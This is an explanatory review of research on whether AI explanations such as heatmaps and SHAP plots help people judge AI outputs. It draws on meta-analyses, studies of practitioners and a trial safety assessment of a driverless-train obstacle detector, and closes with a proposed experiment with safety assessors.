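Haag also rated the studies for risk of bias, based partly on whether researchers had assigned participants to groups at random and whether they might have reported results selectively. In the comparison with unexplained advice, the average effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the real benefit of explanations may be even smaller than the full set of studies suggests. Haag found no sign that researchers had failed to publish unfavourable results.

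An average near zero could mean that explanations have almost no effect anywhere, or that they help in some settings and do harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, which estimates the range of true effects to expect in new studies. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74 for explained compared with unexplained advice. If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, explanations could lower accuracy by about six points in one workplace and raise it by about seven in another. If the true effects follow a normal curve with the average and spread that Schemmer and colleagues estimated, explanations would do harm in about four settings out of ten. But the estimate of the spread comes from only 11 comparisons. Haag found that five unusual results accounted for most of the variation in the larger collection, so effects may vary less than the earlier interval suggests.

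Neither analysis identified a type of explanation that works best. Haag's averages were 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences were not statistically significant. Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, but the data are too imprecise to support a conclusion that strong. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be noticeably better or worse than feature attribution.

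Schemmer and colleagues found a larger benefit for text (0.72) than for tables of data (0.01), but both figures are relative to no help. The result for tables comes from only two articles, and 14 of the 23 comparisons for text come from Bansal and colleagues' experiments with reviews and logic questions, so the difference may reflect those particular tasks. Only two of the nine articles used images, which is too few for an estimate relevant to a camera system.

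### Explanations that let people check the answer

In their 2023 review *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld found that explanations did not generally improve people's performance. Their proposed reason, as Müller summarises it, is that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They also argued that researchers should compare people who use an AI with the AI working alone. If the AI does better alone, the person has made the result worse, even if they did better with the AI than without it.

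A little arithmetic shows why verification matters so much. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right a proportion *p* of the time. A person keeps a proportion *a* of its right answers and overturns a proportion *b* of its wrong ones. Together they beat the AI alone only if:

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *p*

If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and a person overturns 10 per cent of its right answers, she must also overturn more than 40 per cent of its wrong ones to be more accurate than the AI alone. An explanation that makes her more sceptical of everything leads her to overturn more wrong answers, but also more right ones. An explanation that lets her check the answer can help her overturn more wrong answers without overturning more right ones, as the highlighted routes did in the hard mazes.

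Müller's review supports this argument for saliency maps. People who saw the maps usually did no better than the AI alone. In the few studies where they did better, people who saw no maps, or deliberately uninformative ones, improved by a similar amount.

Fok and Weld's argument and the benefits that Müller found for detecting biases can both be right, because the two tasks require people to verify different things. A doctor needs to know whether the diagnosis is right, and a saliency map is weak evidence of that because it only shows which parts of the image the AI used. An assessor checking whether a detector relies on the background needs to know exactly that, so a faithful map is direct evidence.

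The comparison with the AI alone is harder to apply to the assessor's work. A trackside detector does not assess its own safety, so there is no AI-only assessment to compare with hers. The comparison would apply if she used a second AI to search test footage for people the detector missed.

### Where the reviews seem to clash

More than half of the studies with a baseline in Müller's review reported a benefit, while the meta-analyses found almost no benefit. This is partly because Müller counted a benefit in any condition, while the meta-analyses averaged over all conditions. The rest of the difference comes largely from the choice of tasks. To make studies easier to compare, Haag excluded those in which people had to predict what the AI would do, including 15 articles in one stage of the search. Schemmer and colleagues also left out AI-focused tasks, so both averages omit the kind of task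 on which Müller found maps most useful. The reviews largely agree on image-focused tasks, where they overlap more.

Another apparent contradiction comes from using different baselines. Schemmer and colleagues' abstract reports that explainable AI had a statistically positive effect on performance, but that explanations had no effect compared with the AI's predictions alone. Both findings are correct because the first compares explained advice with no AI help. A developer who cited the first effect, 0.59, as the benefit of heatmaps would be attributing to them a benefit that came from the AI's predictions.

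Baselines also affect comparisons between kinds of explanation. Standard saliency maps did worse in 76 per cent of the 25 studies that compared them with an extension or a different type of explanation. Müller points out that researchers often design such studies to show that their new method is better. Maps combined with concept-based explanations did better than standard maps in every study that tested the combination. Müller and Klausing later found a less favourable result, that people mostly ignored a repeated background, but their study used a simulated AI and would not have met the review's criteria.

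Researchers also mean different things by explainability, which adds to the confusion. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, surveyed 100 articles and sorted the ways of measuring explainability into six groups. They note that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. Reviewers who search for different terms or accept different measures will collect different studies.

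### Who took part and what they decided

At least 61.8 per cent of the studies in Müller's review used laypeople, mostly recruited online. Domain experts took part in 8.8 per cent (six studies) and AI experts in 5.9 per cent (four studies). Another 16.2 per cent did not describe their participants, and Müller presumes that these were laypeople too. Everyone in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis took part online.

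The reviews include too few experts to show whether expertise changes the results. Only one study in Müller's review examined domain expertise. In that study, radiologists with more expertise benefited from finely detailed maps, while those with less did better with conventional heatmap colours. In another study, AI experts gained no more from maps than laypeople when classifying everyday objects. Haag could not test the effect of people's knowledge of AI because most studies had not reported it.

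The participants' decisions also differed from an assessor's. Müller included AI-focused tasks partly because they could be informative about people who evaluate the safety of computer vision systems. But only two of the 68 studies, both by Adebayo and colleagues, asked participants how strongly they would recommend an AI. Three more asked whether the AI relied on an irrelevant feature. These five studies are the closest evidence on approval decisions, and pooling them with 60 or so others does not add evidence about such decisions.

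Both meta-analyses measured performance by accuracy, so an SMD near zero could conceal a greater readiness to accept wrong answers.

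## How engineers and certifiers use explanations at work

Few of the experiments in those reviews involved professionals. Researchers have mostly studied engineers and certifiers (assessors who formally confirm that a product meets a standard) by watching them work or interviewing them. One assessment company has also described how it examined a safety case that included heatmaps. All of these people resemble the trackside assessor more than online workers do, but most of the studies did not measure whether explanations improved decisions.

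### Watching data scientists look for faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they faced at work, then built these problems into a task and watched 11 data scientists try it. The task used data from the 1994 US census and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

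Each participant received the data, the trained model, a printed tutorial and one of two widely used tools, assigned at random. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can read without a separate explanation method because it adds up one curve per input:

score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(education) + *f*₃(hours worked) + …

A plot of *f*₁ shows how much each age adds to the score or takes away from it.

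One planted fault imitated a common way of filling in missing data. For 10 per cent of the people who earned more than $50,000, the researchers replaced the real age with 38, the average. The model therefore learnt that being 38 predicts a high income, and its predictions spiked at that age. Participants noticed the six problems at very different rates:

| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
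| Average age filled in for some high earners | 4 |
| The same type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded twice, which splits its apparent importance | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Model trained on 1994 data and possibly out of date | 10 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The first four were faults in the data, and participants noticed them on 11 of 44 occasions. They did much better on the last two, perhaps because these depended more on general knowledge of machine learning than on careful reading of a plot. The scoring was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing. Despite missing most of the data faults, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

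One participant saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age and concluded, "All's good!" But the test and the SHAP plot both used the corrupted data, so their agreement was not evidence that the pattern was real. An assessor could make the same mistake by treating a heatmap and a test score as independent support for a detector when both depend on the same photographs.

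Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular, which fits Lee and See's point that people often judge trustworthiness by reputation. Two participants relied on the tools too little because the plots explained less than they had expected.

The observations showed how the mistake happened. People saw something odd, assumed there was a reason for it and moved on. Eleven participants are too few to show how common the mistake is. They all had a tool, so the researchers could not tell whether the tools made people better or worse at finding faults.

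### Reasons for approving a flawed model

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the normal plots. The others saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared the most important. At the end, participants rated how ready the model was for deployment.

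The scrambled plots made people less confident that the model was reasonable but did not significantly change the deployment ratings. Across all groups, 18.3 per cent of participants gave a low rating and 14.2 per cent a neutral one, so about two thirds favoured deploying a model trained on corrupted data.

Very few participants accurately described what the plots' score axis represented. For plots that explained a single prediction, 5.6 per cent did so, and 54.6 per cent did not understand the axis at all. For plots of overall importance, the figures were 1.9 and 48 per cent. Participants who misread the axis often thought that it showed the model's predictions or the correct labels.

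People who misread a plot could still justify deployment by inventing a story that fitted it. One participant approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets. Another, who had seen scrambled plots, cited a person's education, job, marriage and race as an explanation of high income that "makes actual sense". Most participants who gave high ratings relied on intuition from previous projects, and some said they would persuade a customer by asking the customer to trust their judgement.

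These results do not prove that the plots misled people into approving the model, because participants may have ignored the plots and relied on the model's accuracy of about 90 per cent. That would also explain why scrambling made no difference to the ratings. The survey did not include a sound model, so nobody can calculate sensitivity or the criterion from its results. Participants also risked nothing by recommending the model, because nobody was going to use it.

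More experienced participants read the plots more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings, which is encouraging for assessors. But experience explains little of the variation. Kaur and colleagues call the negative correlation between experience and confidence that the explanations were reasonable "strong", but it was −0.17, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in confidence. One participant with two months' experience was worried by the spike in age, while another with four years' saw no warning signs in the scrambled plots.

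### The same work without the tools

In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (*Interpretability Gone Bad*, 2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners to explore a dataset and answer questions about the data and the model. A control group worked without explanation tools. Two groups had fixed plots, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. Two more had interactive tools, one using Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and the other Google's What-If Tool.

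Participants with fixed plots spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. The researchers attribute this to satisficing, the tendency to stop at the first answer that seems good enough.

One example uses a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived, and an engineer must find a change that would reverse the prediction. Raising the passenger's age to 70 seems likely to work because older passengers were less likely to survive, but the prediction stays the same because the passenger is in first class. Cutting the fare from $52.55 to $10 does reverse it. An engineer who looks only at the plot for age may never discover that changing the fare works.

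The result fits the cost-benefit account of checking, in which a convincing explanation makes further work seem unnecessary. Alternatively, the control group may have learnt more because they had to explore the data themselves. In either case, the plots replaced work that would have produced better answers. An assessor who uses heatmaps to spend less time on test results would run a similar risk.

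In 2020, Kaur and colleagues recommended interactive tools to encourage more careful thought. In the 2024 experiment, people with such tools still gave inaccurate answers, reported more mental effort and found the tools harder to use. Previous experience did not prevent inaccurate answers either, according to an exploratory analysis. Accurate answers tended to come from people who were less confident and more sceptical.

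### Explanations passed between colleagues

These experiments tested people working alone, but in companies the person who produces an explanation is often not the one who acts on it. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, including banks, hospitals and manufacturers. They distinguish three roles, which they call model builders, breakers and consumers. Broadly, builders develop a model, breakers look for faults in it and consumers use it.

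Interviewees described explanations as a way to build trust between colleagues as well as trust in the model. People in different roles compare what they think the model does and decide together whether they understand it well enough. This matters to assessors because an explanation made for colleagues may end up in the safety case. For example, ten heatmaps that an engineer picked for their clarity may suit a presentation to managers, but they would be a biased sample for an assessor.

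The assessor's role is closest to the breaker's, except that she works outside the company and cannot easily join its discussions. None of the 22 job titles was safety assessor. Hong and colleagues recruited participants through acquaintances and referrals, so the interviews are better evidence of which roles exist than of how common each practice is.

People in these roles may also need different explanations at different stages. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) studied this for computer vision in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They point out that it is unclear which kind of explanation helps with which step of finding a bug, although explanations are often presented as obvious tools for the task. An engineer testing the trackside detector has to notice that it misses someone, suspect the grey coat and then confirm the suspicion. A heatmap might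 help with the second step but do little for the other two.

Problems can begin when a company decides what its explanations are for, before anyone produces one. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser and colleagues, 2026), eight practitioners at Daimler Truck, one of them a safety engineer, wrote requirements for explanations in a driver-assistance system. They thought aloud as they worked so the researchers could follow their reasoning.

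The practitioners did not agree on what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions, they drifted towards performance and safety, which they found easier to define. They then struggled to turn their ideas into testable requirements. When they checked the finished requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help a user understand or decide something.

These findings are preliminary and come from a single company, and the exercise concerned explanations in general more than explanations for assessors. They still suggest how a safety case could end up with 300 heatmaps and no statement of what the assessor should be able to learn from them. Any heatmap would satisfy the requirement "The system shall explain its detections", however little it revealed.

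### When two explanation methods disagree

An engineer who applies two explanation methods to the same decision may get two different explanations. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. Fresz and colleagues explain that it leaves people unsure which explanation is true. For example, one heatmap might indicate that the trackside detector relied on a worker's vest, and another that it relied on the outline of the whole body.

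Gradient maps and occlusion maps can disagree and both be accurate, because they measure different things. Gradient maps show how slight changes to pixels affect the detector's output, whereas occlusion maps show what happens when part of the image is hidden. If the detector's confidence in a person detection is already near its maximum, a slightly duller vest may make no difference, but hiding the vest may remove the detection. The gradient map would then show low values over the vest, and the occlusion map would show high ones.

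Engineers may never see explanation methods disagree if they run only one. Fresz and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to identify the best method for a given purpose, and said practitioners often choose one that is easy to use. SHAP is a common choice for this reason, even though the interviewees knew of criticisms of it and doubted its reliability.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), researchers showed conflicting explanations to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. For each of two patients whose deterioration an AI had correctly predicted, the clinicians saw two lists of the three factors that had supposedly contributed most to the alert, produced by different methods. For the first patient, one list put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, and the other omitted it. For the second,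 both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The clinicians were not very concerned about the differences as long as the alert was accurate. They treated an alert as a reason to examine the patient, and three pointed out that different explanations could lead to the same decision. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. However, three clinicians, possibly including some of the same people, warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

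This tolerance is reasonable for a clinician, who can examine the patient whichever list is right, but it would be dangerous for an assessor, who needs to know what the AI relies on. If one map shows that the detector uses vests and another that it uses the human form, the maps conflict on the claim she has to judge.

Twelve of the 14 clinicians indicated they trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. One doctor preferred "method two" because it fitted "my ground truth". Anyone who settles a disagreement this way is open to confirmation bias.

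The alerts in the scenarios were always right, so the interviews cannot show what clinicians would do with conflicting explanations of a wrong alert. Rahman and colleagues recorded what people said about the scenarios but did not measure the quality of their decisions.

Disagreement between methods also lets a developer choose which explanation to submit. Suppose that each of five methods has a 40 per cent chance of producing maps that hide the detector's reliance on vests. If the methods err independently, the chance that at least one will hide it is 92 per cent. A developer who tries all five and submits the most sensible-looking maps would probably conceal the fault, perhaps without meaning to. Real methods often share weaknesses, so the figure would differ, but an assessor should ask which methods the developer tried and what each one showed.

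### Good for debugging, weak for certification

For their study of certification, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024. All came from or lived permanently in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The interviewees agreed that explanations had been useful during development. They had used explanations to find errors, check whether a model was behaving plausibly and understand their data better.

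They also described failed projects. In some, the intended readers could not understand the explanations or had no time to study them. In others, nobody knew enough about AI or the subject to tell whether a correlation was real. Some methods also gave different results when people ran them again.

The interviewees were broadly split into two groups over the role of explanations in certification. One group expected explanations to have little influence, either because certifiers could use performance thresholds instead or because explanations of complex systems would never be complete and reliable enough. The other group, which included many people who had used explanations successfully, thought that anything that exposes defects should be part of certification, but still saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and other methods.

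Treating debugging and certification as different tasks makes the two views easier to reconcile. Suppose an explanation method reveals any given fault 30 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. A developer whose model has ten faults will find about three of them, which is well worth the effort since each one helps. A certifier, however, needs assurance about the faults the method may have missed. If she believes there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault and the explanations show no sign of one, she can lower her estimate only to about 15 per cent.

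Two interviewees raised a problem with current certification. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements, but they assume that the evidence itself is correct and have no process for checking it. This assumption can fail for explanations, because a manufacturer can honestly submit a heatmap that misrepresents its system. Either the manufacturer must guarantee that the heatmap is right, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier must examine how the manufacturer produced it, which would require detailed knowledge of explanation methods.

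Another interviewee identified two assumptions from conventional software testing that no longer hold for trained networks. The first is that one test can represent a whole class of similar inputs. It is hard to say which inputs a network treats as similar, and a detector that finds a man in a grey coat at 100 metres may miss him at 105. The second is that a competent programmer will not write code that fails in completely unpredictable ways, but nobody wrote the rules inside a trained network.

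Some interviewees doubted that standards bodies could solve these problems. They argued that explainability is more a matter for social and political debate than for technical committees, whose members may also lack the time to keep up with the research. One proposed changing the basis of certification so that an AI system could be acceptable if it was expected to cause fewer injuries overall.

The authors recruited participants from their own professional networks, choosing people with current projects or publications on AI certification or explanation methods. As they acknowledge, they could therefore expect everyone to consider transparency important. They rated each participant's expertise in both areas from 0 to 4, and six received a 4 for certification. A 4 for explanation methods meant active research, and the certification scale followed similar conventions, so some of the six may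 study certification without practising it. The paper omits most details of their backgrounds to protect their anonymity.

Fresz and colleagues believe that more interviews would not have changed the result, because opinions had already converged. But people in the same professional network may agree partly because they read the same papers and work on the same projects. The interviews are good evidence that informed people see these problems, but weaker evidence of what certifiers in general think.

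Lawyers, consultants and AI specialists expressed related doubts in *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025). The researchers contacted 50 people about the AI Act and interviewed the eight who were interested, none of whom was listed as a certifier. The interviewees complained that the Act does not specify what counts as interpretable and that many organisations lack staff who can use explanation tools properly. Several feared that companies would add superficial explanations just to satisfy the law. They wanted clearer standards, rules tailored to each industry and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out ways of complying under supervision.

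If those fears are justified, assessors will receive more explanations but no better evidence. However, the interviews show only that interviewees expect companies to do this, not that companies already do.

### A trial assessment of a driverless train

The closest real counterpart to the trackside example is safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains that Siemens led from January 2022 to March 2025. The partners developed an AI system to detect obstacles on the line, which is the driver's job on today's regional trains, and wrote a safety case for it. TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic, which assesses railway systems, then examined the safety case as an exercise, so no approval depended on the outcome.

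The company's German-language final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* (Röhrig, 2025), concludes that the project did not fully prove that its safety measures worked. The argument was not yet convincing on several points, including the choice of acceptance criteria, how well the tests represented real operation, and the heatmaps, whose meaning depended strongly on subjective interpretation. Limited resources and data may explain these weaknesses.

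A professional assessor objects to heatmaps as evidence in a safety case because somebody has to decide whether the highlighted area is sensible, and another assessor may decide differently. A test result, by contrast, can be compared with a threshold that the parties agreed in advance. The report contains no figures on how often assessors disagreed.

It was also hard to explain how the individual AI components worked, and unclear whether combining them improved the performance of the whole system. Even a perfect heatmap for one component would not have shown whether the combination helped. For instance, if a camera network and another sensor both miss people in the same conditions, using them together adds little protection, and an explanation of either one alone would not reveal this.

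The most basic problem was that the system did not detect obstacles well enough in its first tests. Better explanations could not have justified approving it. They might have helped the developers find out why it missed obstacles, but Röhrig reports that testers sometimes found dangerous failures that the developers could not correct. This was often because the developers had only limited control over training and could not change the system's behaviour without risking unwanted side effects. The project added a section, nicknamed "Section 2½", to the safety documentation to deal with such uncertainties.

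Röhrig also describes how the assessor's work changed. For conventional technology, assessors mainly check compliance with rules. The current railway software standard, DIN EN 50716, does not recommend AI at any of the four safety integrity levels, and there is no generally accepted set of measures to replace its rules. Assessors of AI systems must therefore judge an argument written for one particular system, and the result depends heavily on their expertise. The two certification experts in Fresz and colleagues' study had worried about this change, in which certifiers can no longer take the evidence as given.

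Similarly, users could not fully check the output of many of the project's AI development tools, even though an error in a tool could seriously affect the finished product. The partners did not examine whether the tools were reliable enough, and Röhrig recommends that future safety cases do so. An assessor could reasonably ask for the software that produces the heatmaps to be examined in the same way.

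Siemens researchers Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) describe the project more positively in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, writing that it laid the foundation for using AI safely in driverless regional trains and that its methods took explainability into account. The two accounts do not contradict each other, because Röhrig also considers the general approach promising. But a developer can truthfully say that a project addressed explainability even if the assessor finds that the resulting explanations do not support the safety claim.

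A project report like this one shows how explanations are used when people also have to deal with missing data, deadlines and unfinished tests. The trial assessment, for example, started late because test data were missing. The report covers only one case, and TÜV Rheinland was not fully independent, since it was a project partner and had led the work on the requirements for the safety case. Readers would normally expect a favourable verdict from an assessor in that position, so its criticisms are more credible. The report does not show whether the assessors would have reached a different conclusion without the heatmaps.

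### Where opinions and performance differ

Professionals trust explanations as debugging tools more than the experiments justify. The people Fresz and colleagues interviewed remembered errors that explanations had helped them find, but the data scientists Kaur and colleagues watched noticed only a quarter of the faults in their data. In the 2024 experiment, practitioners with fixed plots did worse than those with no plots.

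Memory may account for part of the difference. Engineers can remember faults that a heatmap revealed, but not faults that everyone missed because a heatmap looked reassuring, so interviews will tend to overstate the benefits. But the interviewees also knew their own systems and could investigate a suspicion for weeks, while participants in the 2020 survey spent about 44 minutes on unfamiliar data. Explanations may well be more useful to engineers who have the time and knowledge to follow them up.

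Greater interpretability does not always reduce accuracy, so an interviewee in Dhaini and colleagues' study who called the loss "a fundamental trade-off" also claimed more than the evidence supports. On the census data, the readable GAM was 90.7 per cent accurate and the opaque model that SHAP explained was 90.4 per cent accurate. People also read the GAM's plots more accurately and found them less demanding. However, Jia and colleagues found that a neural network did much better for patients on ventilators, so how much accuracy is lost with a readable model depends on the task.

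Almost all of the people Fresz and colleagues interviewed thought explainability could not truly be measured, or at least not without user studies. If they meant a single score for how explainable a system is, they are probably right. But Colin and colleagues measured something narrower when they compared how well people predicted a network's decisions after seeing different saliency maps. An assessment body could use a similar comparison to find out whether heatmaps help its staff reject flawed detectors. Neither the interviews nor the safe.trAIn report can establish this.

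## How to test whether explanations improve a safety assessment

None of the studies above had practising assessors approve or reject AI systems with known faults, both with and without explanations. An assessment body could run such a study for the trackside cameras. For example, 24 assessors could each judge 40 person detectors, 20 of them sound and 20 with a fault known to the researchers. The assessors would read a short dossier on each detector, then approve it, reject it or request more evidence. Only some of the dossiers would include explanations.

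### Choosing the detectors

The researchers would train all 40 detectors themselves. The flawed ones should have several kinds of fault, because heatmaps reveal some kinds better than others. Five might rely on orange vests, five on a maintenance sign in the background and five on the slightly soft focus of one camera. The last five might be poor at finding crouching people. A study that used only background faults would make heatmaps look better than they are. Some faults should also be partial, so that a detector misses perhaps a third of the people in grey coats.

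All 40 detectors should score about equally well on the ordinary tests, or assessors could pick out the flawed ones from their scores. But the study would mostly measure luck if the dossiers contained no clues to the flaws, so each dossier on a flawed detector should normally include one, such as a table showing that 97 per cent of the people in the training photographs wore vests.

The researchers also have to define "sound", since every detector misses some people. They could require a sound detector to find at least 95 per cent of people in each of a dozen conditions, such as fog, dark clothing and crouching. *G4 & the balanced metric family* explains that medical researchers often have to rely on a panel of independent experts for the right answers. Planting the faults avoids this reliance on opinion.

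### Assessors and time

The participants should be practising assessors, because the main open question is whether the earlier findings apply to them. If there are too few, safety engineers who have written safety cases would be better substitutes than students or online workers. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a seminar about testing explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) suggest that ordinary people could play job applicants in a study of hiring software. They expect specialists such as hiring managers to be harder to imitate. A study that uses substitutes should therefore have at least a few real assessors judge the same detectors, to check whether the two groups respond similarly to explanations.

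At 20 minutes per detector, 40 detectors would take about 13 hours, or two working days. A real assessment takes weeks, so the results would apply best to an assessor's first reading of the evidence. The researchers could test whether more time removes the effect of an explanation by asking a few assessors to spend a whole day on one detector.

### The share of flawed detectors and the scoring rule

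Assessors need to know how the researchers will judge their decisions. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that a study can show people's decisions to be flawed only if it gave them enough information to work out the best decision, including the available choices, how each one is scored and how common each situation is. Of 39 studies that reported shortcomings in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. If assessors lack this information, researchers can't tell whether one who approves a doubtful detector was careless or reasonably assumed that nearly all the detectors were sound.

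The researchers could tell assessors that half of the detectors are flawed, and deduct points as follows:

- approving a flawed detector: 2 points
- rejecting a sound detector: 1 point
- requesting more evidence: half a point

If an assessor thinks the probability of a flaw is *p*, she expects to lose 2*p* points by approving, 1 − *p* by rejecting and 0.5 by requesting evidence. Her best choice is to approve when *p* is below 25 per cent, reject when it is above 50 per cent and request evidence in between.

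A penalty of two points is enough, even for a mistake that could kill someone, because flawed detectors are much more common in the study than in practice. Suppose that one real system in 20 is flawed and that approving it does 38 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The odds of a flaw are then 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 38 gives 2. In the study the odds are even, so with a two-point penalty, approving a detector requires the same strength of evidence as it would in practice.

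Radiologists have a different custom. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* recommends that readers in a study should not know how common abnormalities are. Keeping assessors similarly uninformed would be closer to their normal work, and a comparison between randomly assigned groups would still be fair. But the researchers could not say that assessors were too lenient, because each assessor might have guessed differently how common problems were.

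Half is also a higher share than some researchers advise. For a study in which doctors correct an image classifier, Stumpf and colleagues recommend three AI mistakes in 20 images, because people who see many mistakes may quickly lose trust. At that rate, only six of 40 detectors would be flawed, and missing one would change an assessor's miss rate by 17 percentage points. With 20 flawed detectors, it would change the rate by only 5 points, which makes the result much more precise. However, assessors who expect a flaw in every second dossier will stay alert, so the study cannot reproduce complacency after a long run of sound systems. Testing that would need a separate experiment with one flawed detector near the end of such a run.

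### What to record

The main outcomes are the share of flawed detectors assessors approve and the share of sound detectors they reject. Researchers should report both, because together they show whether explanations changed assessors' ability to find flaws or only their readiness to approve. Researchers should also choose the main comparison before seeing results.

Asking for more evidence is useful only if that evidence would reveal the fault. Each assessor should therefore name the test she wants, and the researchers should check whether it would do so. For example, testing the vest detector on photographs of people in grey coats would reveal its fault.

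Assessors should also give a reason for each decision. If an assessor rejects 14 flawed detectors but identifies the planted fault in only eight, she may have rejected the other six out of general suspicion. Two markers who do not know which material she saw should judge whether each reason matches the fault.

Assessors in every group should give their reasons after each decision rather than while making it, because thinking aloud may change how they use the explanations. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, asked 11 people to think aloud while they made decisions with an AI's help. Their preferences differed from those of people who had done the same task silently, and the researchers suspect that talking had made them think harder about the explanations. Knowing that they must justify a decision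 afterwards may still make assessors more careful, but they also have to justify their decisions at work.

Confidence is most useful when stated as a probability. Before deciding, the assessor could state the probability *p* that the detector is flawed and receive a penalty of (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 for a flawed detector and 0 for a sound one. She then expects the lowest average penalty when she states the probability she believes. If she believes it is 30 per cent, she expects an average penalty of 0.21 for saying 30 per cent and 0.30 for saying zero.

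Comparing this probability with the assessor's decision helps show where she went wrong. If she gives the vest detector a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, she has misread the evidence or started with the wrong expectations. If she gives it 40 per cent and still approves it, she has noticed the danger but chosen badly, because a request has a higher expected score at that probability. An explanation might help with the first mistake, but a clearer decision procedure would help more with the second.

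Finally, the researchers should record how long assessors spend on each part of the dossier. If heatmaps cause assessors to miss more flaws and halve the time they spend on test results, the shorter time spent on those results may explain the missed flaws.

### What to compare explanations with

The study could use five versions of each dossier. The figures in the last column are invented, to show how the choice of comparison affects the conclusion.

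| Group | Added to the basic dossier | Flawed detectors approved |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | 40% |
| Placebo explanation | Heatmaps of eye-catching areas, unrelated to the detector | 48% |
| Unfaithful explanation | Heatmaps that conceal the fault | 60% |
| Faithful explanation | Heatmaps checked against the known fault | 35% |
| Extra test results | Test results that take as long to read as the heatmaps | 20% |

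Comparing assessors who see heatmaps with assessors who see no explanation gives the total effect of adding heatmaps, which here prevent five missed flaws in every 100. All groups should have the same 20 minutes, so that those without heatmaps can spend longer on the test results, as they could in a real assessment.

**Placebo explanation.** Faithful and placebo heatmaps look alike, so any difference between the groups (13 points in the table) comes from what the faithful maps show about the detector. A placebo can also sway assessors. Heat on people would reassure them about every detector, while heat scattered at random might make every detector look broken. The researchers should therefore put about as much heat on people in the placebo maps as in the faithful ones.

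*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) examines data from an earlier experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced an AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while randomly placed placebo highlights raised it by 7.

**Unfaithful explanation.** These maps contain false information, such as heat spread over the whole body when the detector relies on the vest. Testing them shows how much harm a bad explanation method could do. If assessors do equally well with faithful and unfaithful maps, they are probably not using what the maps show. Müller cites a study of visual quality control with a simulated AI in which people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation, although distorted maps made little difference to people estimating ages from faces. The researchers must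 tell this group afterwards that the maps were wrong, so that nobody applies false lessons at work.

**Extra test results.** An assessor with five more minutes could spend them on heatmaps or on extra tests. In the invented results, assessors do better with heatmaps than with no explanation or the placebo, but they miss 15 more flaws per 100 with heatmaps than with extra tests. An assessment body would therefore be right to ask for the extra tests, even if a developer truthfully said that the heatmaps helped.

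This last comparison would unfairly favour the tests if the researchers chose tests with grey coats because they knew about the vest fault. Someone who does not know the faults should therefore choose one standard set of tests and one standard set of photographs for the heatmaps for all 40 detectors. The two kinds of evidence should also cost the developer about the same to produce.

### Why ratings and substitute tasks can mislead

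It would be much easier to ask assessors whether the heatmaps were clear and increased their trust, or to test whether they can predict a detector's output. Buçinca and colleagues examined both methods using a simulated AI that judged whether meals were high in fat. Its explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

In the first experiment, 183 online workers predicted what the AI would decide. This is called a proxy task because it stands in for the task researchers care about. In the second experiment, other workers judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and explanations. Of the workers predicting the AI's decisions, 62 per cent preferred the similar meals, but 63 per cent of those judging the meals preferred the ingredient lists. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

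People preferred explanations that listed ingredients, but explanations that showed similar meals were safer. When the AI gave wrong advice, people judged 63 per cent of the meals correctly when shown similar meals and 48 per cent when shown ingredient lists.

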